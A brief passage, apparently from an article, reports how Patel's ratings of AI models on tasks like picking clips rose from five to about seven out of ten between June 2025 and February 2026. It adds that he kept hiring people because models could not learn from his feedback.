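Patel's own ratings of models, however, rose without the models learning anything from him. In June 2025 he gave them five out of ten for tasks such as picking clips, and in the February 2026 interview he put their work on clips at perhaps seven. He still hired people for such tasks because he had no way to help a model get better at them.
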